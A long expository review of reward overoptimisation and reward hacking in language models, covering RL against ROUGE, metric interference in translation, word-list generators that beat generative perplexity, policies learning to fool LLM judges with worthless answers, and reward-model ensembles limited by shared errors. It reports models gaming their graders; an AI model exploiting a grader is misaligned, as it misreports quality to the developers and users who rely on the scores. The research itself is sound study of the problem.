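In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained one summarisation model by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and another in the usual way, to imitate human summaries. The first model scored higher on ROUGE, which can give a high score to a badly constructed sentence if it contains the right words, but human evaluators found its summaries less readable. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated its readability 4.18, compared with 6.76 for the second model and 7.04 for a third trained on both objectives.

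In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons on which the team trained smaller reward models, and it judged the final text. The team then optimised against the small models and recorded what the large one thought of the results. Its score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the large model's score:

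$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the small reward model. The first term resembles the arithmetic above, in which quality grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The second term is the loss from exploiting errors, which eventually outweighs the first. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 candidates. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

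No person judged the final texts in this experiment, so the curves show only how a small model's scores differed from a large model's. If both models shared a weakness, human readers might have seen quality fall earlier than the curves show. But Stiennon and colleagues found the same general pattern in human labelers' choices.

### Selecting and evaluating with the same metric

Translation offers more evidence from human raters, because developers routinely use learned metrics to select translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both influences a system's output and evaluates it. They generated 20 candidate translations of each source text with the translation model Tower-v2 and chose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric to compare each candidate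 with all the others and keeps the one most similar to them on average. The table shows results for English–Chinese. BLEURT is another learned metric, and MetricX counts errors, so lower MetricX scores are better.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 1.29 |
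| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 1.42 |

Each metric's scores were highest for the translations selected using that metric, and the same happened with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores fell.

Such a table can't show which selection method is best. The translations selected by COMET score better on both COMET and MetricX but worse on chrF. MetricX took no part in the selection, but its scores may still be inflated because related metrics can share errors. In the arithmetic above, a second grader with independent errors would give the best of 16 an average score of 1.25, which equals its average quality. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first grader's, it would give 1.88 and overstate the gain by half. Pombal and colleagues found this effect on individual translations,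 where selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less than selecting by COMET did.

Human ratings from WMT's 2024 evaluation confirm the distortion. Pombal and colleagues compared a larger version of Tower-v2, which used COMET to select its translations, with systems that had not used COMET. For English–Chinese, its COMET scores were higher than its human scores justified. It ranked first on the automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

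Switching to another metric did not solve the problem. In comparisons between this system and its competitors, COMET's soft pairwise accuracy against the human ratings was 0.828, while MetricX reached 0.822 and chrF 0.596. Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct COMET by predicting what it would have scored without interference. They trained the predictor on other metrics' scores for translations that COMET had not influenced. With their main set of metrics, accuracy was still 0.828, although it rose from 0.678 to 0.685 on the strongest systems. Variants that used only reference-based metrics reached up to 0.866.

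Selection can still improve quality when it inflates the grader's scores. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, generated up to 1,024 candidates and chose the best with a version of CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference translation. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese translations for each model size, with and without selection. The average rating rose from 44.7 to 67.4 out of 100 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 69.4 to 74.6 for one with 72 billion, slightly above the human reference at 73.5. BLEU and a variant of chrF had started to fall after 16 to 32 candidates, so these overlap metrics did not reflect a real improvement. The annotators rated only the results for one candidate and for 1,024, so quality might have peaked in between.

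The same procedure seems to have gone wrong for English–Icelandic, which the models translated badly. Scores on all the learned metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, while scores on the overlap metrics fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found translations that mixed in unrelated languages such as Chinese. They collected no human ratings for this language pair, but a translation partly in Chinese is of little use to an Icelandic reader. The metric was useful for choosing among mostly competent candidates, but became unreliable when the candidates were unlike the translations on which such metrics are usually trained and tested.

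Tan and colleagues also reproduced a published method that trains a translation model by reinforcement learning, with a larger CometKiwi as the only reward. After this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored lower on English–Chinese on all five metrics used for checking, including three learned ones. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on the learned metrics, but its BLEU score fell from 35.2 to 27.8. No one rated these outputs, so it is unclear whether the larger model had improved.

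### The automatic and human rankings at WMT in 2025

The automatic ranking from the 2025 evaluation can be compared with the human ranking that replaced it. As *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains, the organisers averaged five graders for most language pairs: CometKiwi, MetricX, XCOMET (a relative of COMET) and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They rescaled the average to run from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst. The human ranking used ratings from professional annotators and other fluent speakers. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) published both sets of results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

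Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system from Tencent, ranked first in the automatic evaluation in 15 of the 16 language pairs. In the human ranking, it tied for first in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human ranking, reaching the top group in 14 pairs.

Tencent's team used metrics as training rewards but, as far as the organisers' list of methods shows, did not use one to select translations. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) lists the rewards as a larger version of XCOMET, an LLM judge with a prompt from the same family as the organisers', and a check on terminology. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain the gap between the two rankings. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in its size class in 10 language pairs. Tencent's team also noted that models tended to produce repetitive text late in this kind of training. For the next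 version, the developers replaced the single overall score with a rubric, according to *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025).

Command A allows a closer comparison because the human evaluation often included both the plain model and a version prepared for the competition. Its developers tuned that version on preferences, had it reason step by step, and chose among up to 20 candidate translations mainly by MetricX. The table leaves out Maasai, where every system's translations were almost unusable. Lower automatic scores are better. Human scores run from 0 to 100, except for Korean, where errors count as negative points.

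| Language pair | Automatic: plain | Automatic: prepared | People: plain | People: prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

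The automatic ranking shows a large improvement in all seven languages. Human ratings also improved in the first three, but they showed no significant difference for Italian and Korean, and were worse for the prepared version in German and far worse in Arabic. The effect of selection can't be separated from that of training with these data.

Much of the drop for Egyptian Arabic probably comes from systems translating into Modern Standard Arabic instead. The individual scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* show that all three learned metrics scored the prepared version higher than the plain model, as did Command A, which was judging a version of itself. Only GPT-4.1 agreed with people in scoring the plain model higher. The metrics' failure to account for dialect also affected systems that had not been optimised against metrics, so it would have existed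 without optimisation. Selecting translations with such a metric does not correct the problem and may favour the wrong dialect.

Other systems moved in both directions. Among the 18 machine systems that people rated for English–Japanese, In2x, which used minimum Bayes risk decoding, fell from 2nd in the automatic ranking to 12th in the human ranking. KIKIS, which chose its output with an LLM, fell from 6th to joint 13th. Mistral Medium, which the organisers prompted for a single translation, rose from 10th to 3rd. But Algharb, which selected its translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding and a trained reranker, also rose, from 7th to 2nd, and people ranked it first for English–Chinese. Metric-based selection therefore doesn't predict a fall on its own, but it makes the automatic score a poor guide to which systems have really improved.

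### A metric that word lists can beat

A grader can agree reasonably well with people on ordinary systems and still give excellent scores to nonsense. Researchers who build diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it word by word, often report generative perplexity. This measures how predictable the text is to another language model, usually GPT-2. For a model $G$ that writes texts $X$ of $L$ tokens, and a scoring model $R$, it is

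$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim G}\big[\log R(X)\big]\right),$$

and lower is better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that the best possible score goes to a model that always writes the single text GPT-2 finds most probable. Such a model would beat one that wrote exactly like GPT-2, since GPT-2 itself often writes less probable text.

They then built four generators that involve no training. One prints the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than that of 11 of the 12 trained models. Researchers usually report the variety of tokens within each text as a safeguard against repetition. This generator had more variety than real text, although it produced the same list every time.

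Nine people also compared 35-word openings from the 12 trained models and from real text, in 300 pairs. Across the trained models, the correlation between the human and perplexity rankings is 0.66, calculated from the published scores. The best LLM judge in the study reached 0.67, so perplexity looks about as good. Much of the disagreement comes from CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 but was ranked ninth by people. Without it, the correlation would be 0.89. The human ratings are rough, since people ranked real text only third.

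People did not rate the four untrained generators, but three of the four LLM judges rated them below every trained model. This makes an LLM judge safer than perplexity against generators like these. However, an LLM judge evaluates only one text or pair at a time, so it would not detect a model that wrote the same excellent paragraph every time. A human rater working the same way would also miss it.

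Franca and Tong designed these generators by hand, so the experiment shows that perplexity has an exploitable flaw, but not that training would find it. Their results show a similar effect in trained models that were not designed to exploit the flaw. When CoBit-M and a smaller version of another model, ELF, used more passes per text, their perplexity fell below that of real text, but a separate statistical comparison showed that their output became less like real text.

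### Which flaws will training find?

Most graders have many flaws, and training exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaws training would exploit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using mathematics problems with known answers. An LLM judge compared each response with the correct answer and supplied the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model being trained, determined whether each response was actually correct, and it agreed with a manual audit on 195 of 200 responses. The study measured only correctness, and no reader judged the quality of the writing.

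The team collected 14 kinds of worthless response that judges sometimes accept, such as empty text or unsupported assurances that the answer is right. For a policy to learn one of them, it has to write it by chance, and the judge has to accept it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions into a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $p$ the share of responses that follow the pattern, and $f$ the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4 per cent of responses and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90 per cent of the time but makes up only 0.3 per cent of responses earns fewer than one. Training should therefore find the first pattern sooner, although the second is the judge's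 worse flaw.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and it did not exploit the judge in any of three control runs without intervention. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training data at different rates. Across 36 training runs with seven judges, including the controls, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited was the judge's worst flaw in only 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, exposure correctly predicted which pattern came first every time.

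A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was not a useful predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. The six judges the team measured had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers. One verifier scored 0.979 and the model it was built from scored 0.933, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the less accurate model in only one. Training had made the verifier better at grading genuine attempts but also more likely to accept worthless ones. A newer and larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B, rejected almost every planted pattern but accepted one of them on 85 per cent of problems.

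Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, for a reason that lies in the training method. The policy writes eight responses to each problem, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for that group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses, an accepted one gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The weight is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20 per cent of responses and 0.70 when it accepts 64 per cent. The policy learns much more from a worthless response that fools the judge on a hard problem, where it may be the only one rewarded, than on an easy problem, where several correct responses are rewarded too.

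When the researchers blocked the pattern that had won an earlier run, the policy exploited another one, starting only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure also changes during training, so a measurement at the start can't predict every later flaw. The experiments used small models with planted patterns, and larger policies may discover tricks that nobody has listed.

### What agreement on ordinary text can predict

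A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is a reasonable guide to what a small best-of-n will achieve, if the study compared several candidates for the same prompt. In the English–Japanese ratings, even a search through 1,024 candidates produced large gains. But the correlation mostly reflects common texts, and with enough optimisation the result depends on the highest-scoring texts, which may be so rare that the study included none.

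A study of 500 ordinary texts would miss a flaw that affects one text in a thousand 61 per cent of the time. If one such text did turn up, it would hardly change a rank correlation. Yet choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates would select a wrongly scored text for 64 per cent of prompts. A training run like those of Lyu and colleagues produces 76,800 responses, and if it begins to reward texts affected by the flaw, it will produce more and more of them.

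People can find the same flaw by rating just a few of the winning texts. Among ten texts chosen by best-of-1,024 for different prompts, about six would be misread, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in ten thousand. Ten readings would show that the grader's highest scores no longer identify the best texts, though they would not measure its accuracy precisely.

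## Why should several reward functions be harder to exploit than one?

A text that exploits a mistake in one grader may still get a low score from a second grader that doesn't make the same mistake, so developers often combine several reward functions. They do this in two ways, which have different rationales and fail for different reasons.

### Two kinds of combination

In an ensemble, several graders estimate the same quality, and a formula called an aggregation rule combines their scores into one. For example, a developer might train five reward models on the same human choices between summaries. If the models make different mistakes, a summary that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the other four, so the errors partly cancel.

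The alternative is to reward different qualities. A developer could reward a summariser separately for being faithful to the article and for being brief. Neither reward measures what a summary is worth to readers, but each penalises a fault that the other doesn't. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training of this kind, using a weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. The policy receives the format and length rewards only if its accuracy reward is positive, so it can't get them for a neatly formatted wrong answer.

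A policy may learn to pad its summaries because a reward model gives longer ones higher scores. Adding reward models that don't share this bias will help, even if nobody had thought of padding. A reward for brevity will help even if every reward model has the bias, but the developer has to anticipate the problem.

If two graders score a summary on the same quality and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a score of 10 for brevity and 2 for faithfulness may be right on both counts. Penalising disagreement therefore makes sense within an ensemble but not between different qualities. Even if the scores for faithfulness and brevity were perfectly accurate, the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each, which isn't necessary when all the graders estimate the same thing.

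Some systems combine an ensemble of graders with a check on a specific aspect of quality. Tencent's rewards for its 2025 translation model included two graders of overall quality and a separate check on terminology.

### Rules for combining estimates of the same quality

Graders can differ even when nobody designs them to. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary text often gave their highest scores to different texts. When two models were pretrained with different random seeds, their top-scoring text out of 16 candidates differed more than half the time.

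The simplest rule for combining the scores $m_1,\dots,m_J$ of $J$ graders is the mean, $\bar m=\frac1J\sum_j m_j$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that the mean is not a cautious rule, because a policy can still profit from a text that a single grader overrates. They compare it with two cautious rules. One takes the minimum, $\min_j m_j$, which is too high only if every grader overrates the text. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

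$$\bar m-\lambda\,\frac1J\sum_j\left(m_j-\bar m\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, which ignores a single extreme score in either direction.

In the following invented example, five graders score four texts, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Text | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
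| A, scored correctly | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, overrated by one grader | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| C, underrated by one grader | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| D, overrated by all five | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one grader's mistake. The minimum corrects this but also ranks C, the best of the four, below A. Every rule ranks D first, although it is the worst.

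The best rule for combining scores depends on the kind of error. Suppose four graders each have the flaw described in the previous section, giving 20 points to one average text in a thousand, but each overscores different texts and their other errors are independent. A search through 1,024 candidates has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one overscored text with one grader, and a 98 per cent chance with four. Averaged across the four graders, such a text scores about 5 and the best ordinary candidate about 3.6, so the overscored text is nearly always selected. Averaging therefore makes the flaw easier to exploit, whereas under the minimum a text gains nothing unless all four graders overscore it.

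If the graders make only normally distributed errors, taking the mean of their scores works better than taking the minimum. With four independent errors of variance 1, the error of the mean has a variance of 0.25 and the error of the minimum 0.49, which is about as noisy as the mean of two graders. In best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, but the differences between rules were small, and a larger reward model, rather than people, judged the texts.

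*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) tries to get the benefits of both rules by combining an ordinary reward with the lowest reward in the ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses only the lowest reward, but reduces the computing resources the ensemble needs by having its graders share one language model and differ only in the final layer that produces the score. This sharing probably also makes the graders more likely to make the same errors.

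Banerjee and colleagues increase the KL penalty, rather than lowering the score, for texts on which the graders disagree, so the policy moves less towards those texts. In a simulation with three possible responses and known rewards, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39 to 0.15 per cent. The simulation and their proof both assume that the rewards are right on average for every text, so neither covers a case like text D.

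### Making the scores comparable

The minimum and the median compare graders' scores with each other, so they need a common zero, which reward models trained on pairs of texts lack. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 3, and another scores them 12 and 11. The minimum is 1 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the second model has no influence at all. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small term to the training objective,

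$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

Taking the mean requires scores in comparable units, because a judge that scores from 0 to 100 would outweigh one that scores from 1 to 5. The judges don't need a common zero when the mean is used to choose between answers to one prompt, since adding a constant to a judge's scores raises the mean of every answer equally. The penalty for disagreement is even more sensitive to units. If a developer multiplies all scores by ten, the mean grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so a value of $\lambda$ that suited the old scale penalises disagreement far too heavily on the new one. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

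### Averaging the models themselves

A large ensemble is expensive, because every grader has to score every text. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the reward models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{avg}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than one of the originals. This works only if all the models started from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough to average.

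Averaging the weights of several reward models also suppresses rare quirks more than averaging their scores does. Suppose a share $p$ of training runs learns to use some feature of a text. In a simplified model that Ramé and colleagues analyse, the feature's effect on the score is proportional to $p$ when scores are averaged and to $p^2$ when weights are averaged. This is because one part of the network detects the feature and another turns it into points, and averaging the weights multiplies the strength of each part by $p$. A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn keeps 81 per cent of its effect, but one that 20 per cent learn keeps only 4 per cent.

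Weight averaging suppresses mistakes that a few runs picked up from mislabelled examples. It doesn't reduce a preference for length that every run has learned, since $p$ is then 1, a limit that Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't combine models with different pretraining, and it gives no measure of disagreement. *Rewarded soups* (2023) uses weight averaging for the other kind of combination. It trains a separate policy for each of several rewards, then averages the policies' weights.

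### How much error does averaging remove?

Suppose grader $j$ scores a text $q+e_j$, where $q$ is the quality and $e_j$ the error. Each error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two graders have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the averaged error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Js^2+J(J-1)rs^2}{J^2}=s^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{r(J-1)}{J}\right).$$

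The first term shrinks towards zero as the developer adds graders, but the second approaches $rs^2$. The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders whose mean would be equally accurate:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}.$$

It cannot exceed $1/r$. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

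If four graders each have an error variance of 1 and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the four variances add up to 4 and the twelve covariances to 6. Dividing the total of 10 by 16 gives the variance of their average error, 0.625, so the four graders are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Adding more graders of the same kind can never make the group equivalent to more than two independent ones.

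The next table applies this to the earlier best-of-16 example, where quality has a variance of 1 and all errors are normally distributed. The last column shows how much the winner's score exceeds its quality.

| Graders | Error variance | Effective number | Quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
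| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| A perfect grader | 0 | – | 1.77 | 0 |

Using four correlated graders instead of one reduces score inflation by 31 per cent but improves the quality of the chosen text by only 11 per cent. A large drop in score inflation therefore does not imply an equally large gain in quality.

The correlation in these formulas is between the graders' errors, not their scores. In this example, the scores of two graders with independent errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both respond to quality. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between their scores rises to 0.75. Graders can therefore agree closely because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

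### How often do graders share errors?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people set the correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The average correlation fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, so difficulty explains little of the original correlation. The task was classification, and correlations may differ when judges score the quality of longer texts.

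Shared errors limit reinforcement learning in the same way. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the optimal policy for the mean of $n$ reward models under a KL penalty. If the reward models are right on average, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on a perfect reward, and the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If they share a bias, the policy approaches the one that the biased reward would produce, and adding reward models only makes this more reliable. The paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

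Reward models are likely to share errors because developers usually train them on the same human choices, often starting from the same language model. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to reflect uncertainty on borderline cases but underestimate it on texts far from their training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation tends to produce such texts. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a policy's responses by whether they contained word choices that the reward model's training data did not support. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.91 per cent of the time for familiar text and 58.10 per cent for unfamiliar text, and the share of unfamiliar text grew during training. A larger reward model, not people, decided which response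 was better. The study tested one reward model at a time, so it does not show whether several models share these errors.

The correlation between graders' errors on ordinary text may underestimate their correlation on optimised text. If the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, four graders that were equivalent to 2.5 independent ones become equivalent to 1.2.

Selection also favours shared errors, even if the correlation between graders' errors stays the same. In the best-of-16 example, each grader's error is half shared and half individual. With one grader, the winner's score is overstated by 1.25 points, of which 0.62 are shared error and 0.62 individual. With four graders, the overstatement is 0.87 points, of which 0.69 are shared and 0.17 individual. The shared part grows because averaging reduces the individual errors, so selection depends more on the shared ones. *Reinforcement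 Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers to mathematics problems fell.

### Disagreement and shared error

Since shared errors limit what an ensemble can do, a developer would like to detect them from the graders' scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They first work out what disagreement measures. If disagreement is the variance of the graders' scores for one text, and no grader is generally stricter than another on that prompt, its expected value is

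$$s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r).$$

Adding this to the variance of the averaged error gives $s^2$, so each grader's error variance splits into a part that remains after averaging and a part that appears as disagreement. With four graders and an error variance of 1, the split changes with the correlation as follows.

| Error correlation | Left after averaging | Visible as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
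| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Graders that share the same errors agree with each other, so an ensemble can be least reliable when its graders disagree least. Accurate graders also agree, and a developer can't tell from the scores which case applies. Suppose four graders all give answer A 7 points and answer B 5. The answers may deserve exactly those scores, or A may deserve only 4 and all four graders overrate it by 3 points because it is long. The eight scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

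This limits what a penalty for disagreement can do. It can stop a policy from exploiting a single faulty grader, but text D in the earlier example would receive no penalty. Choosing texts for extra training by how much the graders disagree about them may miss shared errors for the same reason. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a pilot with three pairs of training runs and found no reliable benefit. However, the pilot was too small to rule one out, and a held-out grader judged the results instead of people.

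A developer therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a trusted measure to score a small number of samples, then chooses the ensemble weights that do best on them. This can reduce the influence of a poor grader. But if every grader overrates long answers by 3 points, every weighted average of their scores will too.

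The outside measure has errors too. If they are independent of the graders' errors, they look exactly like an error that all the graders share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the graders' averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, but the variance appeared to be 1.121 when measured against a reference with an error variance of 0.5. They correct this by measuring the averaged error against two references and taking the covariance of the results. Independent reference errors cancel in the covariance, which was 0.623 in the simulation.

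The correction fails if the references share errors with each other or with the ensemble, so two reward models trained on similar data are a poor choice of references. A human reader and a program that checks answers would be better where the task allows it.

Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how far best-of-n can inflate the score. For $n$ candidates, apart from any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

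$$\sqrt{2v\ln n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the averaged error if that error is normal. For the four correlated graders and 16 candidates, the limit is 1.86 points, about twice the actual 0.87. It grows slowly, by only 58 per cent from 16 candidates to 1,024. But it assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, which excludes the grader that gives 20 points to one text in a thousand. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning that moves the policy to texts on which the graders' errors are different.

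### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. Five reward models from three families scored the answers, and the researchers tried every combination of the five. An answer counted as good if its result matched the known solution, so neither people nor a held-out grader judged the final choice.

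Averaging the scores of all five reward models instead of using a single model reduced score inflation by 0.107 points on the study's common scale (95 per cent interval 0.080 to 0.139). The share of problems where the chosen answer was correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). In the worked example above, the effect was also large on inflation and small on quality.

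The researchers compared six rules on 120 test problems. The table converts the published averages into numbers of problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which estimates shared influences from the scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights that minimise the estimated error variance | 13 |

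None of the other rules differed significantly from the mean, and the three that did better were ahead by one problem. On score inflation, only the rule that minimised error variance did as well as the mean. All the rules missed most of the possible gain. The 32 candidates included a correct answer for 44 of the 120 problems, and choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for 12.

The test was too small to show that the rules are equally good. The generator answered correctly only about 3 per cent of the time, so few problems could distinguish the rules. The rules might rank differently with a stronger generator, or on a task where the reward models make different kinds of error. The audit also used mathematics problems, which have a single correct result, so it doesn't show whether ensembles choose writing that readers prefer.

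An earlier audit in the same paper used two small generators and measured errors against a held-out reward model. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.55. The true correlation could be higher or lower, because the held-out model's own errors can look like errors shared by the four, and any mistakes it has in common with them would hide some of the shared error.

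Afrin and Shihab then checked how much such a result depends on the choice of held-out model by having two reward models from different families score the same answers. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other. No program can supply the correct answer to an open-ended prompt, and two held-out models whose rankings conflict can't both represent readers' judgements.

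## How well have ensembles of reward models and judges worked?

Ensembles of reward models have improved text in most published experiments, but automatic graders, not people, measured the improvement. In several experiments, the model that judged the final text had also labelled the ensemble's training data.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test with language models in 2023. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which uses a large reward model in place of human raters. Their large model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. They used it to label the better of two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, then trained small reward models on those labels. In some experiments they reversed a random 25 per cent of the labels, because human raters disagree with each other about that often.

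Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. The team used the ensembles to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, by best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates or by reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

With reward models of 44 million parameters, the large model's final score for best-of-n was about 30 per cent higher with an ensemble than with the average single reward model, and about 75 per cent higher when some labels were reversed. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Win rates are clearer, so the table shows how often the large model scored the ensemble's text higher than a single reward model's, with a quarter of the labels reversed.

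| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, mean minus penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, averaging the scores was hardly better than using one model, but penalising disagreement between the models helped. Averaging may have helped so little because the policy moved towards texts that only some of the models rated highly. When a policy was trained on the mean score of the 44-million-parameter models, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold. With the penalty, it grew by about 20 per cent.

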